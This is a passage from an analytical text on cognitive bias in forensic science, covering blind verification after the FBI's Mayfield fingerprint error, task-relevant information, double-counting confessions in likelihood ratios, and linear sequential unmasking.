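The experiment is weaker evidence about what verifiers do at work. Specialists who receive a famous expert's answers in a study may well suspect a trap, and answering "inconclusive" has no consequences for them. In casework, the same answer would mean refusing to confirm a colleague's identification. The 28 specialists with a worksheet also made only four errors in about 168 answers, but that sample is too small to rule out that a prompt occasionally leads an expert to make a false identification. The firearms study covers a different discipline, but its setting is closer to ordinary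 verification, so it is the better guide to whether colleagues defer to each other.

### Massey, Wieners and Moses

Several members of the international panel thought knowledge of Terry Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations of print 17 in the Mayfield case. According to one summary of their view, disagreement "was not an expected response" at the FBI Laboratory. In its *Assessment of the Causes*, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found insufficient evidence for this.

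John Massey, the verifier, left no notes on his reasoning and declined to be interviewed. An unsigned memorandum in his name, possibly a draft, states that the print was too poor to be of value, which does not explain why he had verified the identification. The inspector general therefore relied on other people's accounts. According to Wieners, Massey insisted on waiting for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of working from the screen images. Massey did not depend on Green for assignments, reviews or promotion. Several colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's conclusion influence him.

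The first of these facts is good evidence that Massey did not rush. The others mostly concern pressure, but a verifier who respects his colleague's judgment can be biased without any pressure. Michael Wieners, for example, was a unit chief and had no need to please Green, but he told the inspector general that knowing Green's and Massey's conclusions had biased his own review because he thought so highly of their skill. At the time, he reviewed their results and concurred without carrying out a complete examination.

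The inspector general was right that this admission reveals little about the FBI's verification procedures, because Wieners was not acting as a formal verifier. But it does show how knowing of a skilled colleague's identification could influence an experienced FBI examiner, and Massey knew that Green had made one. The colleagues' assurances about Massey don't outweigh this evidence, since people often fail to notice bias even in themselves.

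The inspector general also considered it significant that Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed expert, had agreed with the FBI. Moses did not work for the bureau, so he had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague. Mayfield's lawyers had selected him, so any loyalty to them would have inclined him to disagree. His agreement is fair evidence that an examiner could make the mistake without office pressure.

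Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion, so his agreement is not evidence that the conclusion had no influence. In a later presentation on the error, he described finding eight matching minutiae and wrote that "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His words do not show that the FBI swayed him, because he attributed the shift to the eight minutiae, and he had never seen or read of two different people's prints sharing so many. But he would probably have agreed whether knowing the FBI's answer was a strong influence or the prints were similar enough to mislead everyone. His agreement is therefore almost no help in telling the two explanations apart, which would have required an examiner who had not heard the FBI's conclusion.

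The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion and still rejected the match. Knowing it therefore did not make agreement inevitable, at least for examiners at another institution who already had doubts.

The examiners' agreement does not prove that Green's conclusion influenced the others. If Massey, Wieners and Moses had worked independently, each with a 28 percent chance of error (the higher of Koehler and Liu's two rates), all three would have repeated Green's mistake only about 2 percent of the time. But the case became famous because nobody at the laboratory stopped the error. If Massey had refused to verify the match, there might have been no Mayfield case to explain. Print 17 may also have been more misleading than the prints in Koehler and Liu's test. The inspector general was right that the evidence did not prove the panel's claim, but wrong to count Moses against it. The office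 repeated the argument in its 2011 follow-up review.

### Thousands of identifications without a dispute

The laboratory's general record was more worrying than anything known about Massey. Its rules required a supervisor or unit chief to resolve any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001 and his unit had completed thousands of identifications, but he had never had to resolve such a disagreement.

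If the unit had made 2,000 identifications and one in 500 had produced a dispute that reached him, the chance of his seeing none would be less than 2 percent. Disputes therefore almost certainly reached him less often than once in 500 identifications. But a verifier who judged the prints afresh should have disagreed occasionally through ordinary inconsistency alone.

The inspector general also offered a more favourable explanation, that examiners who know a colleague will check their work may declare an identification only when they are very sure. Many prints in casework are also easier than those in research studies. Both factors probably contributed, but neither makes it likely that verifiers would never disagree over thousands of identifications if verification was a demanding test.

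Some disagreements may never have reached Wieners. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 2011 review, examiners at the time could choose their own verifier, and if the verifier declined to confirm the identification, a supervisor could choose another. Nobody had to record this. But all the FBI examiners interviewed for the original investigation said that refusals were extremely unusual.

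Firearms examiners report similar records. An opinion article in Scientific American describes a prominent examiner who testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years of practice he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. But in the blind reviews of the firearms field study, examiners disagreed on more than 40% of conclusions. Scurich and Albright mention a 2024 incident in which three examiners in Rhode Island's crime laboratory all declared an identification, even though the marks came from different types of gun and a match was therefore impossible.

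### Bias cascade and bias snowball

Bias can spread through an investigation when a verifier defers to a colleague. Dror, Morgan and colleagues (2017) distinguish two patterns in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*.

A bias cascade occurs when irrelevant information passes from one stage of an investigation to the next. In some places, the person who collects evidence at a crime scene later examines it in the laboratory. She may have needed to hear the detectives' theory to search the scene, but it should not affect how she reads a fingerprint. She still knows the theory when she reaches the laboratory, so it can bias the examination as well as the search.

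In a bias snowball, each person influenced by the information adds their own conclusion to it, so the next person receives more biasing information than the last. For example, a DNA analyst might know that a witness has identified the suspect, which makes her more likely to find a match. A bite-mark examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA result. If his conclusion also implicates the suspect, a jury may count the witness three times and the DNA twice.

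Dror classes non-blind verification as a bias cascade, because whatever misled the first examiner can mislead the second. By his definition, it can also be a bias snowball, because a verifier who reads the case file and the first examiner's conclusion receives the original information plus a judgment that it may already have influenced. Removing a confession from the verifier's file would stop the cascade, but the confession could still influence him through his colleague's conclusion, so the laboratory has to withhold both the confession and the conclusion.

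After the first identification, the agents' findings about Mayfield and the laboratory's confidence in the fingerprint reinforced each other. Moses' testimony could have added to this effect, because if the FBI's conclusion influenced him at all, the judge heard part of that conclusion again from a supposedly independent expert.

Dror, Morgan and colleagues recommend that different people handle different stages and pass on only what the next person needs. They would leave combining the evidence to the detective, a case manager or the jury.

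### How the FBI introduced blind verification

Soon after the Mayfield error, the FBI had different examiners recheck 16 earlier identifications from computer searches of digital images, without telling them the original examiners' conclusions. The new examiners confirmed all 16 and identified three more prints from the same submissions, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* (2006). The result is reassuring but limited. Even if blind examiners rejected one identification in six, they would still confirm 16 in a row about 5 percent of the time. The recheck also covered only identifications, so an examiner who knew its purpose could have guessed the earlier conclusions.

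A review team from other FBI units and outside organizations proposed one blind verification in each laboratory report for routine casework. The verifier would receive an extra latent print and an extra exemplar as decoys, and in up to 10 percent of these packages nothing would match. The inspector general noted that a verifier could easily recognize the blind package, because it would come first and contain two unmarked latent prints. The verifier might then examine it very carefully and take less care with the rest of the case. The inspector general's office preferred to put decoys into a small percentage of all verifications, so that any request might contain a false match. One of its consultants warned that convincing decoys would be hard to find, since close non-matches are rare.

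The FBI abandoned the decoys after Wieners and several examiners found realistic ones difficult and time-consuming to prepare. The laboratory decided instead to require blind verification when examiners had identified, excluded or declared inconclusive only one latent print in a case. Other rules required it for certain changed decisions about a single print and for every identification that examiners had reached only after resolving a disagreement. Supervisors could also order it for complex prints.

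When an examiner matched only one print to a suspect, the identification received both an ordinary and a blind verification. These cases are the riskiest because a chance resemblance is unlikely to occur across several prints. The Mayfield identification would have qualified. The laboratory also sent exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification, because if it had sent only identifications, every verifier would have known what the first examiner had decided.

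The FBI took some care to hide the first examiner's conclusion from the blind verifier. A supervisor chose a verifier from a different team, who was less likely to have overheard talk about the case. The verifier received one unmarked photograph of the latent print and saw ordinary photographs instead of screen images, which could have revealed that a computer search had produced the candidate. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the first conclusion from the materials provided.

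The 2011 review concluded that this arrangement met the intent of the recommendation. Every examiner interviewed had by then experienced at least a few disagreements, and the office described "a fundamental shift" in the laboratory's culture, based on its interviews with examiners and managers. A count of disagreements in blind and ordinary verifications would have been much stronger evidence, since examiners who feel free to disagree may still defer.

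The new rules did not cover most identifications. In cases with several identifications, the verifier still knew the first examiner's result, and the FBI still described the verifier's work as an "independent application" of the method. The legal scholar David Kaye disputed this description in *The Inspector General's Follow-up Report on the FBI Latent Fingerprint Unit* (2011). He argued that if someone gives you the answer to a mathematics problem before you solve it, your work is not independent, though it is more independent than if you had been given a full written solution to copy. The FBI's verifiers received the first examiner's documentation along with unmarked photographs of the prints, so Kaye's comparison may have been too generous to the FBI. However, the verifiers also had to document their own examination, which would have made copying harder.

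Ordinary verification also left out most exclusions, although Ulery and colleagues estimated that a blind second examiner would catch about four in five of the wrong ones. The FBI's focus on identifications is understandable, since a false one can put an innocent person in prison. But a wrong exclusion can also harm an innocent suspect by ruling out the person who left the print.

### After two examiners disagree

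Blind verification protects the second examiner's judgment only until the two examiners compare results. In the firearms field study, higher-status examiners had about 2.5 times higher odds of having their proposed conclusion become the final one. They may have been more skilled, but a junior examiner may also defer to a senior one who is wrong. One member of the Mayfield panel had raised this concern about verifiers who had to contradict a supervisor.

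In 2006, the inspector general warned that an examiner could be "talked into" agreement, especially if the alternative was a formal finding that he was wrong. The office suggested giving the prints to new examiners whenever a verifier refused to confirm an identification. The FBI kept its own process, in which the two examiners exchange their work and discuss it, and unresolved disputes go up the chain of command. It partly addressed the concern by adding blind verification of any identification that emerged from a dispute. It also began to require a written record of every disagreement in the case file, including those settled informally. The official report of results still omitted these disagreements, so a defence lawyer would have to obtain the file to learn of one.

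### Practice and costs

The Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent crime laboratory, uses blind verification for some of its firearms cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes the procedure. Managers choose the cases and hide the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second. A manager records both results before the examiners discuss them, so neither can secretly change an answer to match the other's. In the firearms section's ordinary verifications, the second examiner can see the first one's notes.

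According to *Blind testing in firearms*, Houston's section sends every comparison to a second examiner, along with items the first examiner considered unsuitable for comparison. The second examiner therefore can't infer the first examiner's conclusion from the request for verification, as they could in a laboratory that verifies only identifications. A third examiner then reviews the case for technical and administrative problems.

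That is a lot of skilled time for one case, but any proper verification would take most of it, because a non-blind verifier also has to examine both prints from the beginning. Blind verification adds the work of hiding the first result, finding someone who has not heard it, and resolving more disagreements. The first two are harder in a small laboratory, where everyone may know about every major case. The FBI looked for a method that would not slow casework too much, and stopped using its decoys largely because of the work involved. The inspector general had also warned that the fuller documentation required of examiners and verifiers would mean more staff or fewer cases.

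Non-blind verification remains widespread. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon the practice because it can reinforce an error while appearing to corroborate it. They also call for urgent research on how well blind verification works. Their call to abandon non-blind verification goes too far if it would stop a colleague from reading an examiner's notes, since that review can catch a mislabelled finger or an unexplained difference. A laboratory can keep this kind of review without calling it independent confirmation.

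An Oregon court made a similar distinction in April 2024. Dror reports that the court barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before beginning the analysis.

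## Which information an examiner needs: task relevance

A verifier who must not know a colleague's conclusion may still need to know what surface the print was on. A laboratory deciding what to withhold therefore has to distinguish facts that help an examiner from facts that can only bias her. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a short-lived advisory body to the US Department of Justice, proposed a way to do this in 2015.

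### The Commission's definition

The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* advises examiners to rely only on task-relevant information. A fact is task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw a conclusion about the question at hand by correctly applying an accepted method of her discipline to the physical evidence she was asked to examine. Any other fact is task-irrelevant.

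A confession is not task-relevant, because it helps to show who left a fingerprint but not by way of the fingerprint. The Commission rejected the suspect's criminal record and DNA evidence against him on similar grounds. It also rejected the news that another examiner had identified the suspect's print on a different item from the same scene. A juror can infer from that news, as well as an examiner can, that someone who touched one object probably touched another. This case is less obvious than the others because the news is about fingerprints and comes from an expert.

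A fact may be relevant to one task and not to another. A scientist deciding where to look for prints in a burgled house needs to know which window the witness saw the burglar climb through, but the examiner who later compares the prints does not.

The Commission also gave a formal definition. Let $H$ be the proposition that two prints come from the same finger, $A$ the proposition that they come from different fingers, and $E$ what the examiner observes in the two prints. An additional fact $C$ is irrelevant if

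$$p(E\mid H,C)=p(E\mid H)\quad\text{and}\quad p(E\mid A,C)=p(E\mid A)$$

Here $p(E\mid H)$ is the probability of those observations if the prints come from the same finger. A print the suspect left should closely resemble his exemplar whether or not he confessed, and a confession does not make someone else's print resemble it any more closely.

Bayes' rule shows where the confession belongs:

$$\frac{p(H\mid E)}{p(A\mid E)}=\frac{p(E\mid H)}{p(E\mid A)}\times\frac{p(H)}{p(A)}$$

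The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the prints themselves support a common source. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds of a common source before anyone considers the prints. The confession can be both true and highly informative about guilt, since it can greatly increase the prior odds. But it does not change the likelihood ratio, which is what the examiner is responsible for assessing.

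The Commission's main definition of task-relevant information covers only what is "necessary" for the conclusion, but its formal version covers anything that could assist. The formal version is more workable because an examiner can often reach a conclusion without knowing what surface a print was on, but that conclusion is less reliable.

Not everyone accepted the definition. In a *Reply* to critics of their review, Curley and his co-authors pointed out that the Commission's subcommittee had not been unanimous and that the rest of the world had not adopted its proposal. These are fair points about the definition's authority, but they are not reasons to think a confession bears on the likelihood ratio.

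### The case for using context

A rational judge uses all the evidence. Suppose an examiner can't decide whether a smudged print matches, and then learns that the suspect has admitted touching the object. If she wants her answer to be true, she should take the admission into account, since most confessions are true. Thompson (2011) granted this in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, where he quoted a practitioner who asked, "if this so-called bias leads toward the truth, is it really a bias?" Thompson is nonetheless a leading advocate of withholding such facts.

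*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) draws a parallel with statistics. Statisticians often prefer a biased estimator because its estimates tend to fall closer to the true value. For example, someone estimating a small town's accident rate from one year's figures may pull the estimate toward the national average, which biases it but usually makes it more accurate. Curley and colleagues likewise suggested that task-irrelevant context may lead examiners to more accurate decisions.

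Background information can also guide the examination. A suspect's print on a kitchen door means little if he lives in the house, but a laboratory that doesn't know he lives there may spend days examining the door. Thompson reports that Keith Inman and Norah Rudin described laboratories whose tests were useless or even harmful because the analysts had misunderstood the case. Inman and Rudin concluded in 1997 that analysts should know as much as possible, though they later accepted blind procedures in some circumstances. In *Essential Context and Concerns About the "Context Effect"* (2007), De Forest, Bono and colleagues also wanted case context to help define the problem, with as little risk of bias as possible. J. I. Thornton went further in a 2010 letter, rejecting "working blind" as a cure for contextual bias. Thompson, Ford and colleagues published a commentary on the letter in 2011.

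The argument about guidance is a good one, but Champod's opponents pointed out that the person who advises the police need not be the one who compares the prints. A case manager can choose the tests and pass on only what the examiner needs. Crime laboratory directors asked whether this would work in a small laboratory. The Commission's subcommittee replied that case managers were only one option. In its statement, the Commission suggested that two examiners could manage each other's cases.

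The argument that contextual information makes examiners more accurate is harder to answer. Its defenders often compare forensic examiners to physicians, who would be foolish to diagnose a patient from one test while ignoring the symptoms. Thompson replied that a physician makes the final diagnosis, whereas an examiner supplies one piece of evidence to a judge or jury, who decides. He thought examiners were more like the specialist who reads a scan for the physician. In one study he cites, specialists interpreting ultrasound images of the heart made many more false positive errors when they also received the patient's history and symptoms.

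So the specialist's extra knowledge can make the physician's diagnosis worse. Thompson called the legal version of this problem the criminalist's paradox. An examiner who uses the confession may be right more often while making the court more likely to err.

### Counting the confession twice

Suppose the evidence other than the print and the confession leaves even odds that the suspect touched the weapon. The print has a likelihood ratio of 100, meaning that the observed resemblance is 100 times more probable if he left it than if someone else did. The confession has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two are independent apart from their connection to whether he touched the weapon, the court can multiply them:

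$$1\times100\times10=1{,}000$$

The odds are 1,000 to 1. Now suppose the examiner has heard about the confession and unknowingly included it in her assessment of the print. She reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The court hears about the confession separately and multiplies by 10 again, which brings the odds to 10,000 to 1.

The mistake might not matter in this example, because most people would convict at 1,000 to 1 anyway. It matters far more when the rest of the case is weak, such as when the starting odds are 1 to 1,000.

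| Starting odds | Confession counted once | Confession counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) | 10,000 to 1 (99.99%) |
| 1 to 1,000 | Even (50%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |

In the second row, a suspect who has an even chance of having touched the weapon appears almost certain to have done so. The examiner acted rationally. Her figure of 1,000 would have been a sensible summary of the print and the confession together, but the court took it to describe the print alone.

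The court could correct for this by ignoring the confession only if it knew that the examiner had used it and how heavily, and the examiner usually can't tell. The court would also lose a safeguard. An independent fingerprint comparison is one of the few things that might expose a false confession, and an examiner who has relied on the confession is less likely to contradict it.

Thompson's real example is Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape. The victim identified him, and a DNA analyst reported that she could not exclude him as a contributor to a mixed sample. The analyst knew about the identification before she ran the test, and the victim knew the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing excluded him. Knowing about the identification may explain why the analyst misread her results, but this isn't certain, because analysts also misread mixtures without such knowledge.

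Sometimes a confession should not count as evidence at all. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Jane Bolding, a Maryland nurse whom prosecutors accused of killing patients with potassium chloride. She confessed during a 23-hour interrogation and later retracted her confession. The judge excluded it because the police had used illegal coercion, and then acquitted her. Post-mortem examinations had found raised potassium but could not establish that it came from poisoning. If a pathologist had heard about the confession and relied on it to conclude that the patients were poisoned, the excluded confession would have influenced the trial through the medical evidence.

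### What a lower threshold does to an identification

American fingerprint examiners usually report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result rather than a likelihood ratio, so a confession can affect the report only by moving a comparison from one category to another. Thompson (2023) modelled the effects of such changes in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*.

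Thompson assumed that each comparison gives the examiner some degree of perceived similarity. Pairs from the same finger mostly score higher than pairs from different fingers, but the two ranges overlap. The examiner declares an identification above one threshold, an exclusion below another and an inconclusive result in between. He fitted this model to the accuracy study that Noblis and the FBI published in 2011. On a scale where pairs from different fingers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, pairs from the same finger had a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The identification threshold was 2.97 and the exclusion threshold was 1.21.

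The likelihood ratio of a reported identification is the rate of true identifications divided by the rate of false ones. Thompson puts it at about 500 when the examiner's threshold for identification is 2.97 (his published parameters give about 430). If the examiner lowers the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation, the ratio falls by about half. At a threshold of 2, it is about 39. Lowering the threshold increases correct identifications, but it increases false ones by a much larger factor because they are so rare to begin with. The court can't see these differences, because the examiner reports an "identification" in every case.

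Thompson then modeled a simple legal system that includes the examiner. An eyewitness picks out 80 percent of guilty suspects and 30 percent of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies him and the examiner is undecided, it convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. The first three rows of the table are Thompson's. The last row is recalculated from his parameters with only the identification threshold lowered.

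| Identification threshold | Exclusion threshold | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 39 |
| 2.50 | 0.75 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 20 |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 11 |
| 2.00 | 1.25 | 70.7% | 1.93% | 37 |

In Thompson's model, the risk to an innocent suspect roughly quadruples when both thresholds fall by one standard deviation. But when only the identification threshold falls, the risk rises by about a fifth and the ratio hardly changes. Most of the additional wrongful convictions therefore come from innocent people whom the examiner would have excluded but now calls inconclusive, rather than from false identifications. The court convicts these people half the time if the eyewitness has picked them out.

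Lowering both thresholds together is reasonable, since an examiner who has heard a confession may be both reluctant to exclude the suspect and quick to identify him. But the result depends heavily on how courts treat an inconclusive report. If they never convicted on one, lowering the identification threshold alone from 3 to 2 would raise the wrongful conviction rate from about 0.04 percent to 0.7 percent, a 17-fold increase from a much lower base. Thompson says his figures do not estimate real conviction rates. His claim about the value of an identification is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the hypothetical court.

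He also uses the model to set out the best argument against his own position. He scored each correct verdict as +1, each wrongful acquittal as −1 and each wrongful conviction as −10. If the police are usually right, and 900 of every 1,000 suspects are guilty, lowering the thresholds from the first row to the third convicts about 108 more guilty people and 5 more innocent ones, and the total score improves. If only 100 of the 1,000 are guilty, the same change convicts 12 more guilty people and 42 more innocent ones, and the score falls sharply. An examiner who could tell strong cases from weak ones and set her thresholds accordingly might therefore improve the system's overall results.

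Thompson's main answer is that examiners can't tell, because they hear about the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. He reproduces a note by a DNA analyst in Virginia, who had heard that a suspect was wanted for other rapes and wrote, "Need this case to put S. away." The analyst was in no position to judge the other rapes. Thompson also argues that weighing the whole case is not the examiner's job, that lower thresholds put innocent people at more risk, and that an examiner who adjusts her thresholds should at least disclose it. Disclosure would be of limited use, though, because she can disclose only the adjustments she is aware of.

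Examiners could also report the likelihood ratio, as some in Europe do. A jury could then combine a moderately strong print with a confession, whereas an American examiner might have reported only "inconclusive" and the jury would lose that information. This would give the court much of what the defenders of context want. But nobody has properly validated examiners' subjective estimates of likelihood ratios. Thompson also warns that knowing about a confession might inflate an examiner's estimate, even when there is no decision threshold for it to lower.

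### The surface, the search and the single grasp

The surface a print was left on is clearly relevant under the Commission's test. A finger pressed against a curved bottle or a creased bag leaves a distorted print, so the surface affects how different two prints from the same finger are likely to look. Michael Wieners was right to ask about it in March 2004. The laboratory apparently never received an answer, although its examiners did learn that Mayfield was a Muslim, which was irrelevant to comparing the prints.

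Relevant facts can come with irrelevant ones. An examiner may need to know that a print came from a thin plastic bag, but not that the bag held detonators. She can also misuse a relevant fact. Because a bag is flexible, she could attribute almost any difference between two prints to distortion, and Green attributed several differences to slipping or twisting. Knowing about the surface helps only if the examiner checks that one plausible distortion could have produced all the differences.

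It is less clear whether an examiner should know that a computer search produced the candidate. The FBI took care to hide this when it revised its blind verification. The National Commission on Forensic Science's subcommittee also treated this knowledge as a possible source of bias. In the Commission's replies to public comments on *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, the subcommittee said that, for hits in the national DNA database, the only risk was in telling the analyst that there had been a hit.

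By the formal definition, however, the search is relevant. It makes a close resemblance to an innocent candidate much more probable, so it changes $p(E\mid A)$. An examiner who knows about the search has a reason to require more agreement, but she may instead treat the computer's choice as evidence that the candidate is the right one. A laboratory could avoid relying on her interpretation by setting a stricter standard for all candidates found through searches and having someone else apply it.

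Print 20, the other print on the Madrid bag, is harder to classify. Green had determined that Mayfield did not leave it. If one hand left prints 17 and 20 in a single grasp, Mayfield could not have left print 17 either, however closely it resembled his fingerprint. Wieners and Meagher thought that access to the bag would have prevented the error, but the inspector general doubted that it could have settled whether the prints came from a single grasp.

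Whether the grasp is relevant depends on what the examiner is asked to examine. If her evidence is print 17 alone, the grasp is irrelevant. It would rule Mayfield out, but it would not change how print 17 should look if he had left it. If her evidence is the whole bag, the positions and angles of the prints are part of $E$, and judging whether they fit one hand is recognizably part of a fingerprint examiner's work. The second reading is more sensible here, since nobody else in the justice system is likely to be better at that judgment. The Commission's rule does not specify which reading to use, so whoever decides which evidence goes to the examiner also decides much of what counts as relevant.

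Assuming that prints came from a single grasp can also spread a mistake. If Green had wrongly identified print 20 as Mayfield's, believing that both prints came from one grasp would have been a reason to accept print 17 as well. An examiner should therefore judge each print separately before anyone combines them. Given the inspector general's doubt, a single grasp was only probable, which in 2004 would have been a reason to look again at print 17 but not proof that the FBI was wrong.

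### A child's death and the person who was there

Forensic pathologists have the strongest claim to an exception. They decide the manner of a death, such as accident or homicide, and often can't determine it from the body alone. A drowned man may have jumped, fallen or been pushed. Thompson accepted in 2011 that medical examiners should consider witness statements and the dead person's circumstances and writings, because the law makes them responsible for the final determination.

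In an experiment that Dror and colleagues published in 2021, 133 forensic pathologists read about a young child who had died of head injuries. The medical facts were the same for everyone, but in one version the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and in the other the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Pathologists who read the first version ruled the death a homicide more often. Dror and colleagues regarded the child's race and the caregiver's identity as non-medical information that should not have affected the ruling.

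Many forensic pathologists objected strongly. Critics pointed out that the experiment had changed race and caregiver together, so it could not show which had mattered. This is correct, and it means the result can't be treated as a measure of racial bias. Critics also argued that the caregiver's identity is legitimate evidence, because mothers' boyfriends kill young children more often than grandmothers do.

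Dror and colleagues had also found, in ten years of Nevada death certificates, that pathologists were more likely to choose homicide over accident for Black children under six than for white ones. This doesn't settle the dispute either, because nobody knows the true proportion of homicides in each group.

The critics are right that the caregiver's identity is informative, but a confession is informative too. The caregiver's identity changes the prior odds of homicide without changing how a child's skull fractures from a blow or a fall. Suppose the injuries are equally likely from an accident or an assault, and four out of five such deaths in a boyfriend's care are homicides. A pathologist who uses that figure will rule the death a homicide with 80 percent confidence, and none of that confidence will come from the body. The jury will then hear a medical finding of homicide and, separately,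 that the boyfriend was alone with the child, and may count the same fact twice.

The pathologist does need to know what the caregiver says happened. If he claims that the child rolled off a sofa, a fall from that height makes some injuries far more probable than others. She can test his account against the body, and she would test it the same way if it came from the grandmother.

The dispute is therefore largely about the purpose of a ruling on manner of death. Pathologists currently produce one ruling that serves both as a public record of how people die and as expert evidence against a particular caregiver. The public record should draw on everything, including who was in the house, but the expert evidence should not include the suspicion that the jury has to assess. Pathologists could report separately how strongly the injuries favour assault over accident, and a court could hear that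 opinion without the ruling.

The Commission did not resolve this. One commenter on its draft wanted an exemption for mental health professionals, who also depend on a person's history. The subcommittee refused to list exemptions, partly because each discipline would define task relevance for itself. Leaving the definition to each discipline is practical, since a fingerprint examiner can't say what a pathologist needs. But it also lets a discipline declare that its accepted method includes the whole case file, which would make everything in the file relevant.

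Investigations of suspected murder in hospitals have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it is often unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the people involved. The duty roster is an obvious thing to withhold. If the doctor who decides which deaths look suspicious knows when the suspected nurse was working, the doctor may call a death suspicious partly because the nurse was there. Prosecutors can then count the suspicious deaths on the nurse's shifts and present the total as evidence against her.

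## Linear sequential unmasking: the procedure and the evidence for it

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) controls when a fingerprint examiner sees the suspect's exemplar. She documents the latent print first, and the laboratory limits and records any changes she later makes to that documentation.

### From DNA samples to expert decisions in general

The idea came out of a December 2007 meeting in Washington, where eleven scientists and legal scholars discussed bias in DNA testing. They then published a letter, *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), proposing that analysts interpret a crime-scene sample before seeing any suspect's DNA profile.

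A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person carries at certain locations in the genome, usually two at each. The analyst first lists the alleles in the crime-scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it, and assesses how likely the test was to miss some of their alleles. She writes down which alleles would include or exclude someone as a contributor. Next she sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, works out which profiles the other contributor could have, and updates her record. She also calculates how common those profiles are in the population. She sees the suspect's profile only after completing these steps.

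Suppose the sample shows alleles 12, 14 and 15 at one location, plus a faint peak at 16 that may be noise. The victim has 12 and 14. An analyst who knows that the suspect has 15 and 16 has a reason to accept the peak as real, while one who knows that he has two copies of 15 has a reason to dismiss it. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst decides whether the peak is real before she sees the suspect's profile.

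Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, objected that nobody knew how often such bias occurred in DNA work, so if laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed research, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to an influence that psychologists had found in many other settings. They cited studies of fingerprints, hair and psychological assessment. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, pointed out that several of these studies had tested only students, and that one, on 180 mental health experts, had found no significant bias.

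Krane and his co-authors had the better case for precaution, since interpreting the crime-scene sample first adds little work. But they had no answer to Wells's point about knowing whether the procedure works, and that point applies equally to the later versions.

The 2008 procedure let analysts make unlimited changes to their first reading if they documented them. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible without preventing it. With four co-authors, including Krane, they added limits on changes and a record of the examiner's confidence. They called the result "linear" because the examiner reasons in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

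*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the approach to expert decisions that involve no exemplar, such as a pathologist's ruling on a death. It offered three criteria for deciding what an expert should see first. Dror and Kukucka also hoped to reduce noise, the inconsistency between experts, or in one expert's own decisions, that occurs even without bias. Giving everyone the same facts in the same order should remove one source of noise.

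### The procedure step by step

Applied to a fingerprint comparison, the 2015 version of LSU works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the latent print alone and documents the features she sees.
2. She records how confident she is in each judgment. She can use a number, a phrase or a colour, such as green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. If many of her judgments are uncertain, the laboratory can have several examiners analyse the latent print independently and then agree on a joint reading.
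4. She sees the exemplar and compares the two prints.
5. She may revise her reading of the latent print within set limits, and she records every revision.

Dror and colleagues left the choice of limits open. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the original features. It could let the examiner add features but not delete any. Or it could base the limits on her original confidence, letting her revise tentative judgments fairly freely but either forbidding changes to confident ones or requiring a blind review by another examiner.

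All of these limits would hinder some correct identifications. A 20 percent cap would have stopped many of the identifications in the experiment by Ulery and colleagues, where examiners added an average of 21 percent to their original minutiae. Examiners also changed minutiae in clear areas in 72 percent of identifications. At that rate, a laboratory that treated those areas as high-confidence and made 1,000 identifications a year would have to arrange about 720 blind reviews.

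The real number would probably be lower, because LSU would give examiners a reason to mark the print fully at the start. Marking it fully also takes time. An examiner who wanted to avoid reviews could rate most of her judgments as uncertain, so a laboratory using this limit would need to check whether her ratings reflected her actual confidence.

LSU may also commit an examiner to a first reading that is wrong. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict early on, and their final verdicts tended to agree with it. This agreement doesn't prove that the early verdict made them less willing to change their minds, but writing down an answer probably has some such effect. An examiner who sticks to a misread minutia may see a discrepancy where there is none and wrongly exclude the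 person who left the print.

The confidence-based limit is therefore better than a ban on deletions. It lets the examiner correct a doubtful reading and directs scrutiny to the changes that most need explaining. Even if the first reading is mistaken, the examiner cannot have fitted it to the suspect, as could happen with a later one.

The procedure has no remedy for context in the evidence itself. A handwriting examiner can't study a threatening letter without reading the threat.

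### LSU-E's criteria and the worksheet

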